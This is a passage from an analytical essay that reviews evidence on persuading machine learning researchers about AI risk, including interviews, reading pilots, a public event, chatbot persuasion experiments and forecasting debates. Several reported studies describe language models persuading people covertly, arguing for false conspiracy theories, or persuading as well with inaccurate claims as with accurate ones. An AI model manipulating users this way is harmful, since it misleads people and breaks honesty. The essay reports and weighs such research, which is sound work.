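Researchers who reported a lasting effect did not necessarily become more concerned about AI. Gates asked only for a yes or no, so someone who came away more confident in their objections should also have answered yes. This may have happened quite often, since about 60% of those who had never accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had accepted it. It is a good result for Gates when an unconvinced researcher still remembers an interesting conversation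 half a year later, but it doesn't mean the researcher changed their mind.

There was also no control group. Between the interviews and the follow-up, companies released several striking systems, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and Google's language model PaLM. Russia had invaded Ukraine while the interviews were still going on, and some researchers brought up the invasion, which Gates thought might have made people feel that the world was unstable. A researcher whose views on AI shifted in the spring of 2022 may have credited the interview with a change that was due to PaLM. The researchers were also answering an email from the person who had paid them for a friendly conversation, and most people in that position would rather not reply that it made no difference.

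Gates could have dealt with much of this by interviewing a random half of the volunteers and only surveying the other half, on the same two dates, about their views on AI risk. With about 48 people in each group, the difference between them would have had a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so the comparison would have detected a large effect of the interview but not a small one.

Politeness is a less likely explanation for the 15% who took a new action, because acting takes more effort than being polite. Some of them added comments that mentioned projects and decisions, though Gates could not say in general what the actions were. None of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Seven had told Gates they would not work on it, and five had given no answer. Almost none of them had heard of AI alignment before the interview. Of the 13 people who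 had seemed conditionally interested, 11 answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything. If those 11 had been as likely to act as the people who said no, there would have been only a 4% chance that none of them would act. The result may still be a fluke, because the analysis covered a great many such comparisons, but it is a reason not to treat enthusiasm at the end of a call as a success.

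### Seniority in the two accounts

The statistical analysis gave little support to Gates's early impression, recorded in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, that established researchers resist change more. Gates looked for background traits with a correlation of at least 0.2 with changing one's mind or reporting a lasting effect (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation). Only gender and a few subfields met that threshold, although the analysis also included professional rank, h-index and years since starting a doctorate. Age also made little difference to whether people accepted the arguments, expected AGI soon or wanted to work on alignment. Those who had been in research longer were somewhat more likely to think that AGI would happen, with a correlation of 0.24.

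Hobbhahn's professors therefore look quite different from Gates's interviewees, but neither set of conversations included many professors. Gates's median interviewee was about 30 years old and had started a doctorate six years earlier. Doctoral students were the largest group, at 38 of the 97, and only ten assistant, two associate and three full professors took part. Gates reports that age had little effect, but this mostly compares people in their late twenties with people in their thirties. It is good evidence against views hardening steadily over the first ten years of a research career, but very little evidence about professors of 55.

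Hobbhahn and Gates also recorded different things. Hobbhahn noticed that senior people were quick to dismiss the problem, while Gates talked with each person for up to an hour and counted them as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point. A professor who scoffs at a poster might well accept the argument after half an hour of discussion, and would then appear as a sceptic in Hobbhahn's account and a supporter in Gates's. If that is common, established researchers may need a longer conversation but be no less persuadable by the end. Gates had long conversations with all the interviewees, so we can't tell from the study whether the senior ones needed them more.

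In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that people who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was 0.37 among 67 people (p = 0.002), which means a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about twice in a thousand tries.

Both findings are weaker than they sound. An average can depend on a few people with very high values, and h-indexes in this group ran from 0 to more than 200. When Maheen Shermohammed, who did the statistical analysis, used a method that considers only the order of people's scores, the h-index no longer had a statistically significant relation to accepting the arguments. As for university rank, the analysis covered about 370 correlations between people's backgrounds and their answers. If none of those traits had mattered, about 19 correlations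 should still have passed the usual 5% threshold, and 17 did. The strongest of them would have had a p-value of roughly 0.003, which is close to what Gates found. (With a different way of sorting people into subfields, 26 passed, against about 18 expected by chance, so some of the relations are probably real.)

Still, these results count against one of Hobbhahn's explanations. If status made people less receptive to the argument, the most cited researchers at the best universities should have been the least sympathetic, and there is no sign of that. Status could still affect what they are willing to do or say in public. The AI Impacts surveys found somewhat less concern among people with more years in AI, but this is compatible with Gates's results because Gates interviewed very few veterans.

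### Choosing whom to talk to

Gates hoped to find out whether a persuader could look at a researcher's website, or learn a little about their views, and predict how a conversation would go. If so, targeting researchers by type would save a lot of time.

People's expectations of AI were the most useful predictor of whether they would accept the arguments. Gates describes expecting AGI as roughly a prerequisite for concern. Nearly everyone who accepted the arguments expected AGI at some point, though many who expected it rejected the arguments. This makes sense, because a person who thinks a machine will never run a company has no reason to worry about what goals such a machine would have. The correlations were modest, however, at 0.28 for the alignment argument and 0.27 for instrumental convergence.

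In early 2022, a substantial minority of interviewees did not meet this precondition. Of the 97, 73 said at some point that AGI would happen, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Gates's best example of a general system at the time was GPT-3. Someone trying to persuade researchers today would need to spend much less time discussing whether very capable AI is possible.

A researcher's subfield is the obvious thing to look for on their website. Gates planned to approach more people in reinforcement learning and in inference (drawing conclusions from data by statistical methods), and fewer in optimization and computer vision. But Gates also called the subfield analyses "chaotic" and said that they should not be trusted. The table shows why. It gives the share of researchers in five subfields who never accepted the alignment argument, with researchers grouped first by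 how they described their work in the interview and then by their online profiles.

| Subfield | Never accepted it, by own description | Never accepted it, by online profile |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 62% | 57% |
| Language processing | 57% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 55% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31% | 30% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17% | 18% |

Deep learning researchers were among the more sceptical groups by one method and among the more sympathetic by the other. Computer vision and reinforcement learning researchers differed in the same direction by both methods, but each group had fewer than about 20 people, and the 27-point difference between them by the online-profile method has a margin of error of about 30 points.

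Agreement also shouldn't be the only basis for choosing which subfields to approach, because a persuader who picks those with the most agreement will talk mainly to the people who least need persuading. Computer vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety and among the most likely to reject the alignment argument. Yet when researchers were grouped by how they described their own fields, those in computer vision were more likely than others to say that the interview had changed their mind. Language researchers were less likely to say so, but the six who answered the question about working on the problem were the most interested in doing it.

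Knowing people's views did not help Gates predict who would be affected months later. The next table compares interviewees by their verdict on each argument.

| Verdict in the interview | Number who replied later | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument | 47 | 45% | 19% |
| Did not | 35 | 60% | 9% |
| Accepted instrumental convergence | 46 | 54% | 11% |
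| Did not | 36 | 47% | 19% |

People who accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect but more likely to report an action, and the opposite was true of people who accepted the instrumental convergence argument. There is no good reason for the two arguments to work in opposite ways, so the differences are most likely noise. Estimates of when AGI would arrive were no better as predictors, except that people who put it more than 200 years away seemed less affected. Gates concluded that neither timelines nor sympathy predicted a meaningful effect. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment tended to be more sympathetic. Those who hadn't may have been more likely to act afterwards, but that relation was weak too.

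The only good predictor was whether people said at the end of the interview that they had changed their mind. Saying so had a correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect, and nobody who said no later reported a new action. Gates therefore recommends asking the question. Part of the correlation may come from people wanting to give consistent answers about the same conversation. The question also can't help anyone decide whom to approach, because people answer it only after the conversation.

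There is still a case for adapting to the individual once a conversation has started, as opposed to sorting researchers beforehand. Interviewees who considered working on alignment seem to have asked whether it was close enough to what they already did. Gates and Hobbhahn both conclude that a persuader should bring concrete problems that fit the listener's research, but neither compared this approach with a general one.

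### The person asking the questions

Gates thought it probably helped that the interviewer was noticeably friendly, knew a decent amount about both AI and the safety arguments, and was a Stanford postdoc who had done some AI work at Berkeley. Gates also thought interviewers probably need to belong to the interviewee's world in some way, though they need not be senior. A doctoral student can influence a supervisor, and faculty often told Gates that their graduate students guided their research.

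Gates conducted all 97 interviews, so no one can estimate from them how much the interviewer mattered. But the difference between interviewers may explain some of the contrast with Hobbhahn's conversations. Gates had a doctorate and a well-known university behind the invitation, paid people for their time, and asked for their opinions before offering any argument. Hobbhahn was often a student raising an unfamiliar subject with someone who had not asked to hear about it. A professor could respond quite differently to the two while being equally open to the claim itself. Measuring the interviewer's effect would require randomly assigning professors to several interviewers of different rank.

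### Arkose

Gates then founded Arkose, which turned the interviews into a service. Its staff had calls with mid-career machine learning professionals, introduced the risks to those new to them, and discussed research directions, funding and jobs that might suit each person. Gates later handed its management to Victoria Brook and moved to FAR AI, another safety organisation.

Arkose reports that its calls averaged 37 minutes and that 96% of participants had only one. It emailed between 200 and 500 researchers a week, mostly authors at leading conferences, and 2.3% responded. According to an Arkose funding appeal, these emails produced 62% of its calls. Arkose judged that 46% of the people on those calls had known nothing about AI safety and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. The rest of its calls came mainly through referrals and applications from people who already knew the subject.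 Fewer than three in ten of all participants were therefore new to the subject, so Arkose's overall results are mostly about helping people who already had some interest.

Arkose's staff stressed to professors that safety was a serious field where they could publish at top conferences and win grants, and pointed out open funds that matched their work. This addresses the obstacles of invested skills and status much more than disbelief. It is also close to what Gates and Hobbhahn recommend, but Arkose did not publish separate results for professors, so we can't tell whether it worked better on them.

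Only 52% of the 311 participants gave feedback straight after the call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If the call did not speed up anyone else's involvement, the share is about 41% of all participants. Arkose had earlier published a more detailed breakdown for its first 161 calls, with answers from 86 people. Of these, 53 expected to get involved up to three months sooner, 12 expected to get involved three to twelve months sooner, and three reported a significant change of trajectory.

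On the day of their call, most participants reported a modest effect. To know that the call had moved them forward by two months, they would have had to predict both what they would do next and what they would have done without it. Arkose says that a second form, sent after six months, showed people taking "a variety of concrete actions". Without a comparison group, the form can't show how many would have taken those actions anyway, particularly among people who had applied for a call because they already wanted to move into the field. When a reader asked about career changes and publications, Arkose said it could not share specific cases because of privacy.

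Arkose last appealed for $200,000, which together with its remaining money would have paid for another year and between 300 and 800 calls. That is at least $250 a call, and possibly more than twice that. This would be good value if even one call in a hundred brought in an established researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, but Arkose had no way to show that this happened. Several funders said it was close to meeting their standard, but none provided enough money, and it closed in 2025. It expected its public lists of safety papers, jobs and interested professors to stay online, with less frequent updates.

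## Experiments on readings, talks and personal dialogue

Gates and Arkose had no comparison group, so neither could separate the effect of a conversation from changes that would have happened anyway. Experimenters can separate the two by randomly assigning participants to different messages. Only one randomized experiment seems to have involved AI researchers, and it tested short texts. In the strongest experiments on dialogue, members of the public talked with a chatbot about conspiracy theories or politics.

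### What researchers like to read

In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 machine learning researchers, drawn at random from the authors at three leading conferences, to go through eight introductions to AI safety, which took around three and a half hours in total. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

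*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports that the researchers' favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Gates's talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to language researchers came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research was less popular. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning and a talk by Carlsmith on the case for catastrophe came last. Gates and Burns thought the three least popular pieces were great, and had the impression that other people worried about AI risk liked them too.

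In written comments, participants often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk.

One reader of the results objected that the favourites may have been rated higher only because agreeing with them meant accepting less. Steinhardt's posts contrast an engineering approach, which extrapolates from problems in current systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems. A researcher can agree with nearly all of that and still put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. Agreeing with Carlsmith's talk means accepting much more. Gates and Burns did not ask how much each piece had changed anyone's mind, and the most persuasive pieces could easily differ from the highest rated. For example, a researcher might give Steinhardt's posts a 6 and keep her risk estimate at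 2%, then give Carlsmith's talk a 3 but raise her estimate to 4% because one of the six steps in its argument was new to her.

Gates's talk is a partial exception, since researchers liked it even though it deals directly with the arguments for AI risk. Perhaps they enjoyed hearing what their colleagues had said. They were also rating a talk by one of the people running the survey.

The design also leaves other explanations open. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, so Carlsmith came straight after the favourite and may have suffered by comparison. Tiredness can't be the main reason for the low ratings, because Gates's talk came near the end. The pieces also carried their authors' names, so participants may have preferred those by machine learning researchers because of who wrote them. To test this, Gates and Burns would have had to give some people Cotra's essay under Steinhardt's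 name. The pilot provides decent evidence about which texts a researcher will finish without irritation, which matters if they would otherwise stop reading, but very little evidence about which texts persuade.

### Field's four passages

Field's survey measured opinions before and after a reading. Respondents rated the nine statements about AI, read one randomly assigned passage, which took less than five minutes, and then rated the statements again. Three of the four passages were warnings: Russell's summary of the alignment problem; an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about technologies other than AI; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control was a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

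Of the 111 respondents, 87 got past the reading. Field found a slight trend towards more concern, but no statistically significant shift. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some reacted sharply to arguments based on trends, and one wrote that anyone "with a scientific brain" knows not to extrapolate from a set of data points.

Field suggests that people may be defensive, and that similar responses to such different texts point to robust world views. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If the 87 participants were spread evenly, about 22 read each passage. Answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. With groups that small, comparing only the final answers for two passages gives an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, and a poor chance of detecting anything much smaller. Field's academics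 and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. The experiment would probably have detected the effect of a five-minute passage only if it moved academics more than half of the way to the safety researchers' position.

Taking each person's earlier answers into account removes some of the noise. If answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the detectable difference between two passages would fall to about 0.6 points, which is still a large effect to expect from a short text. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 230 readers per passage, or about 900 in all. Only 8% of the people Field emailed got past the reading, so at the same rate, a study would need to email more than 11,000 people.

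The result is more informative about the passages taken together, because a before-and-after comparison of all 87 readers could have detected an average shift of about a quarter of a point. A large general shift is therefore unlikely. Established researchers may still have reacted differently from the other readers, but the sample included few of them and was far too small to analyze by group.

### An evening at Harvard

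On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, a co-author of the book and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of the physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

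They matched 89 people's anonymous answers from before and after. When asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, 29 people chose a higher band afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people's answers changed depended strongly on how much they said they had known about the arguments beforehand.

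| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. If experts had been as likely to move up as everyone else, the chance that none of them would do so was about 1%. But their rate can't be distinguished from that of the people who knew "a great deal", because at that group's rate, ten people would include no upward movers about one time in twelve. Two people moving down is far too few to show that the event made experts less worried.

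The experts were not necessarily stubborn. They started with roughly the same probabilities as the newcomers and had presumably updated on the main arguments long before. Another explanation, offered by Kestin and Soares, is that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the point that language models may understand human values because they learn from human data.

Part of the pattern may also arise because participants reported their prior familiarity only after the event. People who changed their answer because they had just learned a lot might well have concluded that they had known only a little before.

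Familiarity with AI risk is also different from seniority. A retired chemist can be new to the subject, and an undergraduate who runs a safety reading group may call herself an expert. Only eight of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject. Students, staff and faculty as a group did not differ significantly from people outside academia, but the group had only 25 members.

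The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and there was no comparison group. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33% to 22%.

The event would also have looked much less effective with a sceptical audience, even if it had worked equally well on them. The newcomers went from roughly 50% to 62%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. A professor who starts at 2% and whose odds rise by the same factor ends up at 3.2%. Both numbers fall in the survey's lowest band, "under 5%", so the survey would record no change.

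### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The best evidence on dialogue comes from people who believe conspiracy theories, whom psychologists had considered almost impossible to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against this explanation over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

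In one experiment, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group on a scale from 0 to 100, and in another it fell by 12.3 points more. The effect in the first experiment had not faded significantly at follow-ups ten days and two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The headline results, a drop of about 20% that lasted two months, still stood.

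The effect was smaller, about six points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. This fits the idea that connected beliefs protect one another from change, though the protection here was far from complete. People with more trust in AI and in institutions changed their minds more.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand then tried to find out which feature of the dialogue mattered. Their paper *Just the Facts* (2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 people in all. In one, they altered a single feature at a time.

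| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants see the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. The others could still have differed somewhat from it, because the experiment could not reliably detect gaps smaller than six or seven points.

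In these experiments, switching from convincing to explaining, as Hobbhahn did with AI researchers, made no detectable difference to how much people changed their minds. It may still make a professor more willing to talk. The results give less support to Gates's comparison of the interviews to therapy, because the chatbot's larger successes were associated with factual argument, not with building rapport or telling stories. A friendly manner may matter more when the persuader is a person, who can annoy or embarrass the listener.

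Age, though prominent in the common view of professors, had no clear effect. *Just the Facts* estimates that a participant 14 years older than another changed their mind by 0.4 points less, with a margin of error of about three points either way. However, a statistical search for differences between people in the 2024 experiments ranked age among the more important traits, so it may still matter. Participants in both papers were ordinary adults, so the results for older participants may not apply to older professors.

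### Does it matter who is speaking?

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people gave way because they thought a machine was impartial. All 955 participants talked to a language model, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5, and the label made no significant difference. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% clearly took their partner for a human and 21% suspected an AI, but the results did not depend on this. The researchers measured belief only straight after the conversation.

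In other experiments, the speaker's identity mattered more. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being perceived as AI, so being seen as a machine is a handicap. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a model that argued for the consensus view among economists persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

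These findings are compatible if people care less about what kind of speaker they hear than about whether the speaker has an ulterior motive. In that case, an unknown doctoral student could persuade a professor more easily than a well-known advocate whose job depends on AI risk. No experiment has tested this with AI researchers. The Boissin experiment also can't show how a professor responds to someone junior in the same field, because an anonymous "expert" in an online study has no position in the listener's profession.

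### Why a professor is a harder case

A chatbot arguing with someone who believes a conspiracy theory knows far more about the subject than that person does, and it can cite facts that count heavily against the theory. Someone explaining AI risk to a professor of machine learning often knows less than the professor about how the systems work, and the disputed claims are forecasts, which can't be checked against the record. If facts are the main thing that changes people's minds, a conversation about whether power-seeking would scale up to the disempowerment of humanity should have a smaller effect than one about the moon landings, even if the professor is perfectly open-minded.

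The comparison is also unfair to sceptical professors because they may be right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which the model argued for conspiracy theories instead of against them, and persuaded people. Because this method can talk people into false beliefs as well as out of them, its success is no evidence about which side is correct. If such a method were shown to work on professors, people worried about AI would still have to ask whether it worked because their arguments were good.

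### Tailoring and staying power

Experiments on political opinions are closer to the case of AI risk in one respect, because informed people disagree about both. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. In some debates the opponent could see the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

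When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two humans. Without it, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than humans, and having it did not detectably help humans. On topics where opinions were strongest, the increase with the informed GPT-4 was still estimated at 64% but was no longer statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the debate but not later, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

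Larger experiments make tailoring look much less powerful. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 77,000 British adults and found that personalising the model's arguments added an average of only 0.43 percentage points to a shift of around ten. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of about 1,800 Americans each, on immigration and on schools. Messages tailored to the individual persuaded people no more than a generic one, and the studies were large enough to detect a difference of two points. Tailoring did have an effect in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, where people gave higher ratings to political messages that matched their ideology and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them.

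These results suggest that targeting researchers by type would help little. Giving a model someone's age, education and politics made it only slightly more persuasive, so a persuader who knows only that a professor works on computer vision will probably not gain much either, particularly as Gates found subfield to be an unreliable predictor. Tailoring arguments to what a person already believes about AI could still work better than tailoring them to demographic traits.

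Effects on political opinions also fade. In the experiments with 77,000 people, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had elite debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people discuss political issues with strangers by text. Each group shifted opinions by about 5 to 10 points. Five to ten months later, the humans' average effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9.

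That is a reason for caution about the lasting effects that Gates's interviewees reported after a similar interval, since people may sincerely say that a conversation affected them even when their opinions have returned to what they were before. Belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months, perhaps because a fact that undermines a theory continues to undermine it, whereas friends and the news constantly influence political opinions. Views about AI risk are probably somewhere between the two. A professor who has accepted that a particular safety test misses some failures may remember that, but how much they worry in general will change with whatever happens in AI next.

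People in a paid study also give the persuader several minutes of attention, which is hard to get elsewhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI assistant worked arguments about universal basic income into people's everyday conversations with it. Only 44% of that group had even one conversation in which the assistant argued its side, and their views hardly changed.

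### Dialogue and community messaging compared

Three of the experiments compared conversations with single messages, which shows how much a persuader gains by answering objections as they come up.

| Experiment | The single message | Effect compared with a dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | A reply to the participant's own stated reasons | 79% as large |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | A general text of 200 words | 66% to 71% as large |
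| Argyle and colleagues | A general text, or one fitted to the person | No clear difference |

A single message evidently has most of the effect of a conversation, at least with the public. The plausible range for the 79% is 58% to 101%, so these figures don't prove that replying to someone's own reasons works better than sending a general text. In the 2025 experiments, giving the model a participant's written reasons in advance also added very little, although participants could raise the same reasons during the chat.

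Addressing the listener's own objection probably matters most with AI researchers. A professor's doubts may all rest on one point, whereas someone with a passing opinion about school policy may have no firm objection, so any good argument could persuade them. An email exchange might provide much of the benefit of a call. The persuader would ask the professor for their strongest objection and answer it in a page, which would take less of everyone's time and give the professor something to check.

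Dialogue takes much more of a speaker's time per person than a talk does. The two people on stage at the Harvard event spent about two hours between them, or less than a minute for each of the 180 listeners. Gates spent 40 to 60 minutes on each interview, roughly seventy times as much. There is no experimental evidence that conversation is anywhere near seventy times as persuasive. But most of the Harvard audience is irrelevant to someone who wants to reach professors. If the whole audience resembled the 89 people in the study, about 16 were faculty or academic researchers, and the event took seven or eight minutes of speakers' time for each of them. By that measure, dialogue takes less than seven times as long per person, and it can reach professors who would never have come to a public lecture.

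A chatbot would remove most of the cost, since it can hold thousands of conversations at once. But AI researchers might not listen to it. They know that a company trained the model, and may distrust it for that reason. They would also have good reason to check its claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but inaccurate claims were about as effective as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

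Social pressure can distort the results of both talks and private conversations. A professor who asks a sceptical question at a public talk has taken a position in front of people who may be colleagues. In a private conversation, the professor may agree out of politeness, or resist because conceding to a student is awkward. Reading a text alone involves the least pressure. Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed they were debating an AI conceded more, possibly because losing to a machine is less embarrassing, though they may instead have guessed that the more impressive opponents were machines. Boissin and colleagues, who controlled what people were told, found no such difference.

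Conversations may also harden people's views. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, opinions tended to move away from the opponent's position in every condition except the one with the well-informed GPT-4. Participants had spent ten minutes defending a side the experimenters had assigned them, and may have talked themselves into it. If so, a conversation that becomes a contest is risky because it makes a professor argue for scepticism at length. However, presenting the exchange as a debate did no detectable harm in *Just the Facts*, perhaps because those participants were responding to a better-informed partner and did not have to win.

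Poor arguments may also make people harder to persuade later. In *Just the Facts*, participants who had heard weak arguments against their theory changed their minds less in response to good ones, while just having heard counterarguments before made no difference. This is only a correlation, and firm believers probably judge every opposing argument to be weak. Still, it somewhat supports the worry that clumsy outreach uses up a professor's patience. An essay with a bad argument does this to every reader, and its author may never find out, whereas in conversation a persuader can see that an argument has failed and drop it.

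### The experiment nobody seems to have run

December 2026 searches of recent preprints found no study that randomly assigned established AI researchers to a general message or a personal dialogue. The only relevant results were Field's passages and the Harvard event, and neither compared dialogue with anything else.

A feasible experiment would ask researchers with at least ten years in the field for their probabilities for the main steps of the argument and their strongest objection. A quarter of them would then read a good general text, a quarter would receive a written reply to their objection, a quarter would have a 45-minute call, and the rest would read something unrelated. Six months later, someone who had played no part in persuading them would ask the same questions again. The analysis should compare changes in odds rather than percentage points.

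With about 100 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference between two formats if one multiplied the odds by 1.5 times as much as the other, assuming that individual changes in the natural log of the odds have a standard deviation of about 1. The dialogues would cost $25,000 at Arkose's minimum of $250 a call, but recruitment would be harder. If researchers responded at the 2.3% rate that Arkose achieved, finding 400 of them would take more than 17,000 emails, or eight to twenty months at Arkose's pace. Senior researchers would probably be the slowest to reply.

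## Long structured debates between sceptics and worried forecasters

Gates's interviews lasted an hour at most, and many of the experimental conversations lasted about ten minutes. Someone with a considered opinion about the future of humanity might need longer to revise it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP surveys, has organised two much longer debates about AI risk.

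### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of disasters including nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophe. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast more accurately. Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

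Some readers thought the exercise had not tested the arguments fairly. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly met the case for AI risk before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even a clever person to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

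### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The institute ran a second project in April and May 2023, before Alexander and McCluskey published these criticisms in July. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for tests that would settle the matter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

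The 11 sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

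Most of the sceptics were not AI researchers, so the project provides only indirect evidence about professors of machine learning, who know more about the systems and have careers in the field to protect. But a superforecaster who decides that AI is dangerous does not have to give up a research programme, so if superforecasters also remain unconvinced, having invested in skills the field needs can't be the only reason people resist the argument.

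The recruitment also made persuasion harder. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament that rewarded people for persuading each other, and their forecasts there were still below 1%. Anyone the arguments had moved above 1% was ineligible. The results are therefore weak evidence about how people respond when they first hear the case.

Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They continued the debate on an online forum.

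They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than usual. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. It excluded a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI systems. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction for this reason, and guessed that extinction might be only a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

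### Who moved, and why

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all because the worried group's median fell. In odds, both groups moved by a similar factor, with the sceptics' median rising by a fifth and the worried group's falling by a quarter. The groups were still very far apart after two months of debate, when the worried group's odds were 208 times the sceptics', down from 333 times before the project.

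The debate may not have caused even that much change. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to greater attention to AI risk among officials and the public after the release of GPT-4. One of these three, who had cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, thought a slowdown in AI research had become more likely. Another expected American and European regulation to reduce the risk. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

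Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, while a tenth sceptic only corrected a typing error. In all, 15 of the 22 participants changed their minds to some degree, but the sceptics' changes largely cancelled out. The study had no comparison group of people who followed the same news without joining the debate, and such a group might have changed its forecasts just as much.

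### Scoring a crux

The organisers also wanted to know what would change people's minds later. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers worked out the risk if it did not happen, because the two risks, weighted by the likelihood of each outcome, must average to the person's current estimate.

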